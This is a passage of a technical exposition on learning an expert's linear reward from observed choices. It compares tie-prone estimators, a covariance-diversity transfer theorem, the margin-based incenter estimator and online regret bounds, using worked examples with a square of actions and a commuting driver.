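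Even when the program returns a nonzero solution, that solution may produce ties. This can happen in Example 1 under the same criterion, with the four corners as the available actions and each weight between −2 and 2. (The criterion would be useless on the full square, because there are always alternatives arbitrarily close to the expert's action.) The expert's own weights, (1, −1, 2), give a lead of 2 in each context, while the weights (2, 0, 2) give no lead in context 0 and a lead of 4 in context 1. Both sets of leads add up to 4, and the penalty is the same because the absolute weights also sum to 4 in both cases. For any λ between 0 and 1, these two parameters are the ends of a segment of best solutions, and a solver that returns corner solutions may pick either the expert's own weights or the ones that tie in context 0. This happens because the criterion adds the leads together, so a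 large lead in one context makes up for a tie in another.

A later remedy does worse on this example. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes choosing the reward with the largest gap between the expert's policy and a poor one, such as random actions. In Example 1, random actions score zero on average, and the expert's actions score θ₁ + θ₃/2. θ₂ cancels because the expert turns the second dial down in one context and up in the other. Among weight vectors of length one, the gap is largest in the direction (2, 0, 1), which has θ₂ = 0. The method is meant to avoid uninformative rewards, but here it selects a parameter with a tie.

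Excluding zero also leaves other parameters that make every action optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives the example of a reward with the same positive value everywhere, and warns that a solver may return it. The equivalent in Example 1 would be a fourth feature that always equals 1. Putting a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others gives a vector whose length and sum are both 1, so it satisfies both of those normalisations, but every action is still optimal.

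Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a class of problems in which non-zero rewards fit the observed policy but none makes it strictly better than every alternative. Example 1 is similar when the weights must be non-negative. Without that restriction, some parameters in Example 1 leave no ties, and the only difficulty is choosing one.

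Excluding zero would be enough if the actions filled a disc of radius 1 instead of a square. The expert would then have to give up some of a₁ to move a₂ away from zero, and would choose about (0.71, −0.71) in context 0 and (0.71, 0.71) in context 1. The estimate (1, 0, 0) would predict (1, 0), so a single observation would rule it out. After one observation of each context, only θ* and its positive multiples would remain, along with zero. On the square, the expert can maximize a₁ and still set a₂ freely, so the choices never show how much a₁ the expert would give up for a change in a₂.

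## A transfer theorem that assumes varied feature differences, and what the assumption implies

In the square example, the wrong actions on the edge differ from the expert's only in a₂, which the estimate ignores. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Fatemi and colleagues respond with Theorem 2.2, which assumes that mistakes are more varied. If the wrong actions differ from the expert's in enough directions, the estimate can't give all the differences a score of zero. Some wrong actions must then score strictly higher than the expert's. Those are set-level misses, and Proposition 2.1 already limits how often they occur.

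### The theorem

Fix a tie-breaking rule, and say that a parameter *errs* if it leads to a wrong action with positive probability under that rule. The theorem needs two assumptions beyond those of Proposition 2.1. One is that no feature difference is longer than some number B. The other, which Fatemi and colleagues call *covariance diversity*, is that there is a number λ > 0 such that every parameter θ in Θ that errs satisfies

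E[ δδᵀ | wrong action ] ⪰ λI, where δ = δ(s, pick(s, θ)).

Here δ is the feature difference of the action that θ picks, and the average runs only over contexts in which that action is wrong. The matrix on the left is the second-moment matrix of δ, and I is the identity matrix. The symbol ⪰ means that the inequality holds in every direction: for every vector v of length one,

E[ ⟨v, δ⟩² | wrong action ] ≥ λ.

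If all the wrong actions differed from the expert's along a single line, any v perpendicular to that line would give zero, and no positive λ would work.

Let ε be the bound on the set-level error from Proposition 2.1, which holds with probability at least 1 − β. Under the two assumptions, with the same probability,

action-level error ≤ (B²/λ) × ε.

The proof gives the same inequality with the actual set-level error in place of ε. The theorem therefore guarantees that q, the share of wrong actions that are set-level misses, is at least λ/B².

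### The proof

The proof follows one quantity, the lead of the picked action over the expert's action under the estimate:

g(s) = ⟨θ̂, δ(s, pick(s, θ̂))⟩.

This score gap is never negative, because the picked action has the highest score. It is zero when the expert's action is in the optimal set, even if the tie-breaking rule picks a different action, and positive exactly when there is a set-level miss.

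The mean of g² has an upper bound in terms of the set-level error. Only set-level misses contribute to it, and the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so each contributes at most B²‖θ̂‖². Therefore

E[g²] ≤ set-level error × B²‖θ̂‖².

There is also a lower bound in terms of the action-level error. Contexts in which the picked action is right contribute nothing, so E[g²] equals the action-level error times the mean of g² over the wrong actions. Covariance diversity, applied in the direction of θ̂, makes that mean at least λ‖θ̂‖², which gives

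E[g²] ≥ action-level error × λ‖θ̂‖².

Combining the two bounds and dividing by λ‖θ̂‖² gives the theorem. We can divide because the normalised set Θ doesn't contain zero. If the estimate never errs, the action-level error is already zero, so the second bound isn't needed.

### A case where the factor is exact

A small example with two weights shows that the factor B²/λ can't be improved in general. The expert's parameter is θ* = (−1, −1) and the estimate is θ̂ = (1, 0). There are three kinds of context, and each offers the expert's action and one alternative.

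| Probability | δ of the alternative | ⟨θ*, δ⟩ | ⟨θ̂, δ⟩ | Result under the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | Set-level miss |
| 5% | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | Tie, broken wrongly |
| 90% | (−1, 2)/√5 | −1/√5 | −1/√5 | Right action |

The expert's action is the only best one in every context, since ⟨θ*, δ⟩ is always negative. The set-level error is 5% and the action-level error is 10%, so the true factor is 2.

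All three feature differences have length one, so B = 1. Half of the wrong actions have δ = (1, 0) and half have δ = (0, 1), so their second-moment matrix is half the identity and λ = 1/2 for this estimate. The theorem's factor is therefore also 2. The upper bound holds with equality because the feature difference in the set-level misses is parallel to θ̂ and has the maximum length.

An ordinary estimator can return this estimate. Suppose the observer normalises the weights by θ₁ − 2θ₂ = 1, which both parameters satisfy, and takes J(θ) = −θ₂. The third kind of context then rules nothing out, and the second requires θ₂ ≤ 0. If the data include the second kind of context but not the first, the minimiser of J is (1, 0). With ten observations, this happens a quarter of the time.

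### Allowing some slack

A solver that stops early may return a parameter that violates some of the observed constraints slightly. For this case, Proposition A.6 of the May 2026 version lets the score gap in each observed context be as large as a slack γ, which the program chooses together with θ. Under the same two assumptions, and with probability at least 1 − β,

action-level error ≤ (B²/λ) × ε + γ̂² / (λ‖θ̂‖²).

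The slack adds one variable, so ε comes from the binomial sum with d + 1 in place of d. The proof changes only in the upper bound on E[g²]. A gap of at most γ̂ contributes at most γ̂², and larger gaps occur with probability at most ε. With λ = 1/2 and an estimate of length one, as in the example, a slack of 0.1 adds two percentage points to the bound.

Fatemi and colleagues use this result to decide how long to run a fast approximate algorithm, which repeatedly finds the most violated constraint and moves the parameter to reduce the violation. After N steps, the largest remaining violation is of order 1/√N. Taking as many steps as there are observations makes the slack term of order 1/T, like the set-level bound. The proposition covers the exact minimiser of the program with slack, and Fatemi and colleagues only expect the algorithm's output to behave similarly.

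### The factor is at least the number of weights

The diversity condition holds in each of the d coordinate directions, and adding up those d inequalities gives

E[ ‖δ‖² | wrong action ] ≥ dλ.

The left-hand side is at most B², so B²/λ is at least d. The factor of 2 in the example with two weights is therefore the best case.

This affects the rate. Multiplying the simple form of the set-level bound by at least d gives a bound on the action-level error that is no better than

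2d(d + log(1/β)) / T,

which grows with the square of the number of weights. A summary table in the May 2026 version nevertheless lists the theorem's rate as O(d/T). That is correct only if B²/λ counts as a constant, and it can't stay constant as d grows. For ten weights, 300 observations and β = 0.1, the set-level bound of 4.7% becomes an action-level bound of at least 47%. Similarly, when Fatemi and colleagues remark that the theorem would give regret bounds like those from their other method "up to a constant", the constant is at least d.

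The loss has nothing to do with how common ties are. Even if ties never occur and the two errors are equal, the theorem can't guarantee a q above 1/d. It asks for variation in every direction, but the proof uses only the direction of θ̂. The weaker condition

E[ ⟨θ̂, δ⟩² | wrong action ] ≥ λ‖θ̂‖²

is enough, and it allows a factor as low as 1. However, it is also close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires directly that the average squared score gap among wrong actions is well above zero, and so that they can't all be ties.

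The factor can also be far larger than d. For the driver, with w estimated at 2 and ties going to the faster route, the wrong actions have feature differences of (6, −3) in the rain and (11, −5) during roadworks. Rain accounts for two thirds of the wrong mornings. The two vectors point in almost the same direction, so λ is about 0.025. The longest feature difference on any morning has a squared length of 146, so the factor is about 5,700, although the true factor is 3.

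Most of this excess comes from how the observer measures the features. Let m and e be the driver's two features, negative minutes and negative euros. Suppose the observer replaces them with m + 2e and (5m + 11e)/3. Every objective that was linear in the old features is linear in the new ones, so the driver's choices and both errors stay the same. But the two feature differences become (0, −1) and (1, 0), and λ becomes 1/3. In the proof, B has to cover only the wrong actions that the estimate picks, so B can be 1 and the factor is exactly 3. However, the observer could not have chosen these features in advance, because they depend on which wrong actions the estimate picks.

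### The square example fails the assumption

Covariance diversity fails for the estimate (1, 0, 0) in the square example. If ties go to the largest a₂, the only wrong action is (1, 1) in context 0, with a feature difference of (0, 2, 0). The squared component of this difference in the direction (1, 0, 0) is zero, so no positive λ works. The same is true of any other tie-breaking rule that picks a wrong action on the edge, because a₁ always equals the expert's.

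Choosing a different estimate would not make the theorem apply to the example that motivated it, unless that estimate never errs. The example has three weights, so the assumption requires at least three linearly independent feature differences from wrong actions. Under a fixed rule that picks one action per context, the example's two contexts supply at most two. More generally, if there are only finitely many contexts, the assumption requires every parameter that produces errors to produce them in at least d contexts.

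### On a convex set, the assumption rules out all errors

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires every parameter in Θ that errs to satisfy covariance diversity with the same λ, while Proposition 2.1 requires Θ to be convex. If Θ contains θ*, both requirements can hold only when no parameter in Θ errs.

To see why, take a parameter θ that errs and a parameter θ′ that doesn't. Under θ′, the expert's action is optimal in almost every context, so ⟨θ′, δ⟩ ≤ 0 for every alternative. If θ picks a wrong action with feature difference δ, then

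0 ≤ ⟨θ, δ⟩ ≤ ⟨θ − θ′, δ⟩ ≤ B‖θ − θ′‖.

A wrong action picked by a parameter close to θ′ is therefore a near-tie. Squaring, averaging over the wrong actions and applying covariance diversity in the direction of θ gives

λ‖θ‖² ≤ B²‖θ − θ′‖².

So a parameter that errs has to keep a minimum distance from every parameter that doesn't.

Now suppose that some θ₁ in Θ errs. Since Θ is convex, it contains the line segment from θ* to θ₁. The expert's parameter θ* does not err and θ₁ does, so the segment contains pairs of parameters, one that errs and one that doesn't, as close together as we like. As the distance between them shrinks, the right-hand side of the inequality tends to zero. The left-hand side does not, because the segment never passes through zero and so ‖θ‖ can't become arbitrarily small. This is a contradiction, so no such θ₁ exists.

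The theorem is still true, but its assumptions imply that every parameter in Θ gives the expert's action with probability one, so an observer could choose any of them without looking at the data.

The example with the exact factor has this problem. The segment from θ* = (−1, −1) to θ̂ = (1, 0) consists of the parameters (2t − 1, t − 1) for t between 0 and 1. There are no errors when t is below 1/2. When t is between 1/2 and 1, errors occur only in the first kind of context, where the score gap is 2t − 1. At t = 0.51 the gap is 0.02, and even the weaker condition, in the direction of the parameter itself, requires λ below 0.002. The full condition fails for any positive λ because all the wrong actions have δ = (1, 0). The missing direction appears only at t = 1, where ties in the second kind of context add it and allow λ = 1/2.

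Letting λ depend on θ would avoid the contradiction in some cases. But λ would have to shrink towards zero near the point where errors begin, so there would be no single factor for the whole set.

The simulations in the May 2026 version don't support the theorem either, although Fatemi and colleagues present them as verifying it. In these simulations, Θ contains all weight vectors that add up to one, including the expert's, and the estimates make mistakes on new contexts, so covariance diversity must fail. The measured error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, but the simulated contexts vary continuously, which is a separate reason to expect few ties.

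### How the condition differs from its relative in bandit research

Fatemi and colleagues describe covariance diversity as closely related to a condition from research on bandits, which does not have this problem. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a decision-maker who chooses repeatedly between options and sees the reward only of the chosen one. A *greedy* decision-maker always takes the option that currently looks best, and so may never learn that another is better. Bastani and colleagues show that greed works well with two options if the contexts are varied enough. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, is that for every vector u the context vector X satisfies

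E[ XXᵀ · 1{⟨X, u⟩ ≥ 0} ] ⪰ λ₀I,

where the indicator 1{…} keeps only the contexts on one side of a plane through the origin. It follows that each side has a probability of at least λ₀/x², where x is the greatest length of a context vector. Whatever the current estimates are, both options therefore keep being chosen, in contexts varied enough to learn from.

Half of the space remains half of the space however good the estimate is. The contexts in which an estimate errs, by contrast, become fewer and more alike as the estimate improves. Suppose that each context offers two actions whose features differ by a vector X, drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 1. This distribution satisfies covariate diversity with λ₀ = 1/8. An estimate at a small angle φ to θ*, measured in radians, errs when X falls in one of two opposite wedges of angle φ, where the two parameters rank the actions differently.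 Within those wedges, the smallest mean square in any direction is

(1 − (sin φ)/φ) / 4,

or about φ²/24. At φ = 0.1, which is just under six degrees, the estimate is wrong 3.2% of the time. Ties have probability zero here, so the set-level error is also 3.2% and the true factor is 1. The factor B²/λ is about 2,400, and it would be four times as large at half the angle.

Bastani and colleagues handle near-ties with a separate *margin condition*, which limits the probability that two options have almost the same expected reward under the true parameters. They need it for their fastest rate of learning but not to show that the greedy method converges. In the May 2026 theorem, covariance diversity is instead supposed to control both the variety of the mistakes and their distance from a tie.

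### Repairing the theorem

The proof applies covariance diversity only to θ̂, so the condition need only hold there. In the exact example, the estimate satisfies it with λ = 1/2 even though other parameters on the segment do not. The estimate depends on the data, so λ has to work for whichever estimate the sample produces. If it fails to with probability η, the theorem's conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − β − η.

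The repaired version is valid, but its factor tends to be worst when the estimate is good. Taking θ′ in the distance inequality to be whichever positive multiple of θ* is closest to θ̂ gives

B²/λ ≥ 1 / sin²(angle between θ̂ and θ*)

for any estimate that errs at an angle of less than 90 degrees. At six degrees the factor is at least 91, and at one degree it is more than 3,000. A fixed λ can therefore hold over a growing data set only if the estimates either stay away from the expert's direction or stop making mistakes altogether.

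An observer also can't use the fitting data to check the condition. The estimate is consistent with every observed choice, so any wrong action it picks in an observed context has the same estimated score as the expert's choice. The score gap is zero in all of those contexts, so the second-moment matrix computed from them is zero in the direction of θ̂. The observer could use new contexts in which the expert's choices are known, but counting the wrong actions there would be simpler. The repaired theorem is therefore useful mainly when someone has independent reasons to believe the mistakes are varied.

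Another repair is to replace the convex set with a finite list of candidates that includes θ*. The list has gaps, so it need not contain parameters on both sides of the point where errors begin. The list {θ*, θ̂} from the exact example satisfies covariance diversity with λ = 1/2, because θ* produces no errors.

Proposition 2.1 no longer applies, since a list of two or more candidates is not convex, but a simple count replaces it. A candidate with a set-level error above ε is consistent with all T observations with probability at most (1 − ε)^T, which is at most e^(−εT). With N candidates, the chance that any such candidate survives is at most N times that. So with probability at least 1 − β, every consistent candidate has

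set-level error ≤ log(N/β) / T.

For 1,000 candidates, 300 observations and β = 0.1, this is 3.1%. With ten weights, the diversity factor would raise the figure for action-level error to at least 31%.

On a finite list, however, the observer can avoid the factor by keeping only the candidates whose *picked* action matches the expert's in every observation, rather than every consistent candidate. The expert's parameter always passes this test because its best action is unique. The same count then bounds the action-level error of every remaining candidate by log(N/β)/T, with no assumption about feature differences. In the exact example, this stricter test rejects θ̂ as soon as either of the first two kinds of context appears, whereas the consistency test rejects it only when the first kind appears.

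### The November 2026 version

The November 2026 version of the paper omits the transfer theorem, the assumption of covariance diversity and the proposition with slack, but keeps the approximate algorithm. Theorem 2.2 is now a different result, which was Theorem 2.3 in the May version and bounds the action-level error assuming a margin in the observed contexts. A reference to "Theorem 2.2" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the version.

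## Estimating with a margin so that the best action is unique

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Fatemi and colleagues avoid ties like those on the square by using an estimator that stays away from the boundary of the consistency set. Their Theorem 2.2 bounds the estimator's action-level error by the same ε that Proposition 2.1 gives for the set-level error, without a factor such as B²/λ.

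### The incenter

The estimator is the incenter of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, which is easy to find by hand when there are only two weights. After a week of ordinary and rainy mornings, the driver's consistency set contains the weights w from 2 to 4.5. If the weight on minutes is on the horizontal axis and the weight on euros is on the vertical axis, the two ends of the set are rays at 63.4 and 77.5 degrees. The incenter is the ray halfway between them, at 70.5 degrees, where w is about 2.82. This weight predicts the right route on all three kinds of morning, including roadworks, which the observer has not seen. The lowest consistent weight, 2, has an action-level error of 30% if ties go to the faster route.

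The halfway ray depends on the units. If the observer measures tolls in cents, the incenter gives a w of about 3.25 per euro. That weight also predicts every route correctly, but in other problems changing the units could change the predictions.

With more weights and finitely many actions, the consistency set is a cone with flat faces, and on each face some alternative ties with an observed choice. The incenter is the direction with the largest angle to the nearest face. Errors in the data move the faces, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that the incenter therefore tolerates the largest disturbance of the data. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, had instead proposed the circumcenter, the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains the whole set.

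With two weights, the incenter and the circumcenter are the same ray. With three, the circumcenter can lie on the boundary of the cone. For example, if the cross-section of a narrow cone is a triangle with an obtuse angle, the smallest circle around the triangle has its centre on the longest side. The circumcenter can therefore produce a tie in a context the observer has already seen, which the incenter never does. The circumcenter is also hard to compute, since even finding the largest angle between one candidate and any vector in the cone is NP-hard.

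### A lead as long as the feature difference

If θ is consistent with the data, its distance from the face on which an alternative ties is −⟨θ, δ⟩/‖δ‖, where δ is the feature difference of that alternative. Requiring a distance of at least one from every face gives

⟨θ, δ(s, a)⟩ ≤ −‖δ(s, a)‖ for every available a.

Each alternative must trail the expert's action by at least the length of its feature difference. Fatemi and colleagues express this through the *incenter loss*,

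ℓ(θ, s) = max over all available a of ( ⟨θ, δ(s, a)⟩ + ‖δ(s, a)‖ ),

and their estimator is

θ̂ = the parameter that minimises J(θ) with ℓ(θ, s) ≤ 0 in all T observed contexts.

If J is the squared length of θ, this estimator gives the direction of the incenter. The sine of the angle between θ and a face is the distance to the face divided by the length of θ, so the shortest vector at least one unit from every face has the largest angle to its nearest face. For the driver after the first week, this vector is about (2.74, 7.71), and dividing the second weight by the first gives the 2.82 found above.

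The estimator doesn't need to normalise θ, because θ = 0 gives every action the same value and so violates the margin constraint. Fixing the length of θ could make the constraint impossible to meet, since a short vector can't be one unit away from every face of a narrow cone.

Requiring a minimum lead, rather than any positive lead, avoids cases where there is no best parameter to return. In the driver's first week, for example, the weights that give the observed choices a positive lead are those strictly between 2 and 4.5, and that range has no smallest member. The minimum lead does not have to be the length of δ. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also allow other distances between actions, such as 1 for every action that differs from the expert's. That distance works when there are finitely many actions, but not on the full square, where some alternatives are so close to the expert's action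 that no parameter can give it a lead of 1 over all of them.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the features are bounded, that the consistency set has an interior and that J has a unique minimiser under the constraints. Choose β and ε as in Proposition 2.1, so that the binomial sum for d weights and T observations is at most β. Theorem 2.2 of the November 2026 version then states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the observations,

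P( Opt(s, θ̂) = { a*(s) } ) ≥ 1 − ε.

In all but a share ε of new contexts, the expert's action is the only best one under the estimate. The observer then chooses it under any tie-breaking rule, so the action-level error is at most ε.

The proof applies Campi and Garatti's scenario theorem to the new constraint. For a fixed context, ℓ(θ, s) is a maximum of affine functions of θ, so it is convex in θ. Because the contexts are drawn independently, the estimator solves a scenario program with d variables. With probability at least 1 − β, it therefore satisfies ℓ(θ̂, s) ≤ 0 in all but a share ε of new contexts.

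Now take a new context that satisfies the constraint, and any alternative a in it. The expert's best action is unique, so ⟨θ*, δ(s, a)⟩ is negative and δ(s, a) can't be zero. Its length is then positive, and the constraint gives

⟨θ̂, δ(s, a)⟩ ≤ −‖δ(s, a)‖ < 0.

Every alternative scores strictly below the expert's action, which completes the proof.

The May 2026 version of the theorem also assumed that different actions never have the same features. The November proof doesn't need this assumption, because any alternative with the same features as the expert's action would tie with it under θ*.

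This argument bounds the action-level error directly, without using the set-level error or q, the share of wrong actions that are set-level misses. The observer imposes a stricter constraint on the data, and the scenario theorem limits how often a new context violates it. A tie in a new context counts as a violation because a lead of zero is too small. For ten weights, 300 observations and β = 0.1, the bound on the action-level error is 4.7%, while the transfer theorem of the May version could give a bound no lower than 47%.

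Estimating with a margin loosens the bound slightly when a normalisation would otherwise have removed a weight. Fixing the driver's weight on minutes at 1 left one free weight, and 50 mornings gave a set-level bound of 5.8% with 95% confidence. The margin constraint needs both weights to be free, so d = 2, and the binomial sum gives a bound of 9.1% for the same 50 mornings and confidence level.

The bound can also overstate the error because it counts every context in which the lead is too small, even if the action is right. In the driver example, the estimate after the first week is (2.74, 7.71), which gives the back road a lead of 8.4 over the motorway during roadworks. This is less than the length of the feature difference, 12.1, so these mornings violate the constraint. They make up 10% of all mornings, but the estimate predicts the right route on all of them.

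### The square again

On the square, the margin removes the ties that made (1, 0, 0) fail. Fatemi and colleagues give (2, −2, 6) as a parameter that satisfies the constraint in both contexts. The shortest such parameter is easy to derive.

In context 0, the expert chooses (1, −1). An alternative lowers the first dial by some u and raises the second by some v, with both changes between 0 and 2, so its feature difference is (−u, v, 0). The constraint is

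θ₁u − θ₂v ≥ √(u² + v²).

Setting v = 0 gives θ₁ ≥ 1, and setting u = 0 gives θ₂ ≤ −1. These two conditions are also sufficient, because u + v is at least √(u² + v²).

In context 1, the expert chooses (1, 1). An alternative that lowers the dials by u and v has feature difference (−u, −v, −v), with length √(u² + 2v²), so the same steps give θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ √2.

The shortest vector has θ₁ = 1. Making θ₂ more negative than −1 would lengthen the vector and also require a larger θ₃, so θ₂ = −1 and θ₃ = 1 + √2. The estimate is

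θ̂ = (1, −1, 1 + √2), or about (1, −1, 2.41).

An action then scores a₁ − a₂ in context 0 and a₁ + √2·a₂ in context 1. The only best action is (1, −1) in context 0 and (1, 1) in context 1, the same as for the expert. The estimated third weight differs from the expert's, which is 2, but the action-level error is zero under every tie-breaking rule.

This estimate requires data from both contexts. If the observer has seen only context 0, the shortest vector that meets the constraint is (1, −1, 0), whose best action in context 1 is also (1, −1). If the observer has seen only context 1, the shortest vector is (1, √2/2, √2/2), whose best action in context 0 is (1, 1). Either way, the action-level error is 1/2. The chance that T observations all come from the same context is 2·2^(−T), or about 0.2% for ten observations.

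| Shortest vector with | Set-level error, both contexts seen | Action-level error, both contexts seen | Set-level error, one context seen | Action-level error, one context seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 1 and no margin | 0 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Margin | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The range in the first row covers tie-breaking rules that ignore the context. As with the two normalisations, the better estimator looks slightly worse when judged by set-level error alone. The margin estimator's mistakes disappear once the missing context is observed.

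### When a margin is impossible

The assumption that the consistency set has an interior is equivalent to the estimator having a feasible parameter. Suppose the set contains a ball of radius r around some θ. Then θ stays consistent when moved by r in the direction of any feature difference δ, so ⟨θ, δ⟩ + r‖δ‖ ≤ 0. Dividing by r shows that θ/r satisfies the margin constraint. Conversely, if θ satisfies the margin constraint, moving it by up to one unit in any direction can't make an alternative score higher than the expert's action, so the set contains the unit ball around θ.

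The assumption always holds when each context has finitely many actions. The expert's action has a strict lead under θ* over each alternative, and T observations contain only finitely many alternatives, so the smallest ratio of a lead to the length of its feature difference is positive. Dividing θ* by this ratio gives a parameter that meets every constraint. The ratio may be tiny and may shrink as contexts are added, but the theorem still holds because its bound doesn't depend on the length of the estimate.

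The square has infinitely many actions but still allows a margin because its corners are sharp, whereas a disc allows none. Suppose the features are the action itself, the available actions fill a disc of radius 1, and the expert has θ* = (1, 0) and so chooses (1, 0). An alternative on the edge at an angle φ has a feature difference of length 2 sin(φ/2), and the expert's action leads it in value by 2 sin²(φ/2). The lead divided by this length is sin(φ/2), which falls to zero as the alternative moves towards the expert's action. No multiple of θ* therefore gives the expert's action a large enough lead over all these alternatives. No other direction is consistent with the choice, so the consistency set is a single ray, which has no interior.

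The margin is unnecessary on such a disc, though, because every non-zero parameter has exactly one best point. The set-level and action-level errors are therefore equal, and Proposition 2.1 bounds both. A failure of the interior condition is also easy to notice, because the estimation program then has no solution, whereas covariance diversity could not be checked from the fitting data.

If there are finitely many actions, predicting the expert's action is a classification problem with one class per action. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that their margin is closely related to the one in *support vector machines*, classifiers that keep the boundary between classes as far as possible from the examples. Fatemi and colleagues compare their theorem with *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz. That paper studies classifiers with linear scores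 of this kind and shows that well-designed learning methods can need fewer examples than the general rule of accepting any classifier that fits the data. Theorem 2.2 also concerns one particular method, the minimiser of a J chosen in advance, and like Proposition 2.1 it holds for any number of actions.

### From wrong actions to regret

A bound on the action-level error gives a bound on regret almost immediately. Regret is zero when the picked action is right. When it is wrong, regret is −⟨θ*, δ⟩, which is at most ‖θ*‖·B, where B is again the greatest length of a feature difference. With probability at least 1 − β over the observations, the expected regret in a new context is therefore at most

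‖θ*‖ · B · ε.

This bound can be loose. For the driver, ‖θ*‖·B is about 38 minutes, but no available route is ever more than 7 minutes worse than the best one. An observer who knows such a limit can use it in place of ‖θ*‖·B.

The expected action-level error, averaged over the observations, is at most d/(T + 1), a bound that does not involve β. The argument that bounded the average set-level error by setting one context aside at random also works with the margin constraint. For the square with ten observations, the bound is 3/11, or 27%, although the true value is only about 0.1%.

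These averages also apply when the observer has to act while still learning. In each round, a *learner* estimates θ from all earlier choices, meets a new context, picks an action and then sees what the expert would have done. In round t the learner has t − 1 observations, so once t exceeds d the chance of a wrong action is at most d/t. Adding up these chances, and counting each of the first d rounds as a possible mistake, gives

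expected number of wrong actions in T rounds ≤ d(1 + log(T/d)).

Multiplying the bound on the expected number of mistakes by ‖θ*‖·B gives a bound on the expected *cumulative regret*, the total regret over all rounds. For ten weights, the learner makes on average at most 44 mistakes in 300 rounds and 67 in 3,000. In simulations by Fatemi and colleagues, the incenter also made fewer errors than the estimator without a margin.

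Proposition 2.4 of the November version also bounds the cumulative regret with high probability. With probability at least 1 − η over the whole sequence, it is at most a constant times

‖θ*‖ · B · (d + log(T/η)) · (1 + log(T/d)).

The extra logarithm comes from requiring the error bound to hold in all rounds at once. Estimates from different rounds are not independent because they share data, so Fatemi and colleagues use a concentration inequality for sequences in which only the newest context is unpredictable. If d is fixed, this bound grows like the square of log T. Only the bound on the average is always of order d log T.

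### When an adversary chooses the contexts

The scenario theorem requires independent contexts from one distribution. Besbes and colleagues drop this requirement and let an adversary choose both the true parameter and the contexts. They first consider a single decision after the data are in. If the angle between θ̂ and θ* is less than 90 degrees, the regret from any picked action is at most

‖θ*‖ · B · sin(angle between θ̂ and θ*).

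This holds because the picked action can't score below the expert's under the estimate, so ⟨θ̂, δ⟩ ≥ 0, which limits how negative ⟨θ*, δ⟩ can be. The bound also holds when a tie is broken wrongly, since an estimate close to the expert's direction can tie two actions only if the expert values them almost equally. The circumcenter minimizes the worst possible angle. For the driver after the first week, that angle is 7.0 degrees, and the regret is at most 4.7 minutes on any kind of morning with feature differences no longer than those in the table of routes. But the angle depends on which contexts the adversary has allowed the observer to see, so the bound gives no rate in T.

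Using the circumcenter as the estimate in every round can make cumulative regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Besbes and colleagues show this with a consistency set whose circumcenter lies on the boundary. An adversary offers two actions, one slightly better under the estimate and the other clearly better under the true parameter. The learner picks the wrong one, and the expert's choice adds a constraint that removes only a sliver of the set next to the circumcenter. The adversary can then repeat this with small changes. Besbes and colleagues avoid the problem by enclosing the consistency set in a rounder cone whose centre lies well inside the cone. Every high-regret mistake then removes a useful part of the cone, and cumulative regret is of order d⁴ log T.

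Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, reduce this to order d log T. Gollapudi and colleagues had already reached that order in 2021, but their method keeps every past constraint, so each round takes longer as data accumulate. Sakaue and colleagues use an *online Newton step*, which updates the estimate from the latest mistake and a d × d matrix that summarises earlier ones, so the work per round does not grow with T. They also allow for an imperfect expert, which adds a term that grows with the square root of the total value lost through the expert's mistakes.

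The online method's bound needs no margin and holds however the learner breaks ties. This is consistent with the square example, where ties caused errors for ever, because the online method learns from the action it picked. If a tie goes to the wrong action, the feature difference between that action and the expert's is not zero, and the method uses it to change the estimate. An estimator that only looks for the shortest consistent parameter does not change after this mistake, because the expert's action was already in the optimal set.

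The simplest update of this kind, from earlier work by Bärmann and colleagues, subtracts a small multiple of the feature difference of the picked action. On the square, suppose the learner starts from (1, 0, 0) and sees context 0 first. If the learner picks (1, 1) in the tie, the feature difference is (0, 2, 0), and a step size of 0.1 gives the new estimate (1, −0.2, 0). This estimate breaks the tie correctly in context 0, but with it the learner wrongly picks (1, −1) in context 1. If the contexts alternate and the learner picks the wrong action in every tie, the estimate after five mistakes is (1, −0.2, 0.4), which predicts both of the expert's actions without a tie.

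The bound of order d log T can still grow without limit as T grows. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, obtain a bound that does not depend on T by assuming a gap between the expert's action and all others. For some Δ > 0, every alternative in every round has to satisfy

⟨θ*, δ(s, a)⟩ ≤ −Δ‖δ(s, a)‖.

This is the incenter's constraint with Δ in place of 1 and the true parameter in place of the estimate. It implies that θ*/Δ satisfies the margin constraint in every context, so the incenter program always has a solution. The incenter theorem makes a weaker assumption. It requires a margin only in the observed contexts, and the margin can differ between them.

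To see why the gap stops the regret from growing, let δₜ be the feature difference of the action picked in round t. Let rₜ = ⟨θ̂ₜ − θ*, δₜ⟩, which is the regret plus the picked action's lead under the estimate. This lead is never negative, so rₜ is at least the regret. The gap then gives Δ‖δₜ‖ ≤ rₜ. If rₜ never exceeds M, squaring gives

Δ²‖δₜ‖² ≤ M rₜ.

Write R for the sum of the rₜ. The online method that Sakaue and colleagues use guarantees that R is at most a constant c times the square root of the sum of the ‖δₜ‖². Combining the two inequalities gives R ≤ c√(MR)/Δ, and therefore

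R ≤ c²M/Δ².

The learner does not need to know Δ. If the actual mistakes are small, the first guarantee becomes stronger, which limits the number of further mistakes.

| Contexts | Method | Cumulative regret, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Incenter of all past choices | d log T on average |
| Adversarial | Circumcenter of the consistency set | T in the worst case |
| Adversarial | Centre of an enclosing rounder cone | d⁴ log T |
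| Adversarial | Online Newton step | d log T |
| Adversarial, with a gap Δ | Update from picked actions | 1/Δ², for any T |

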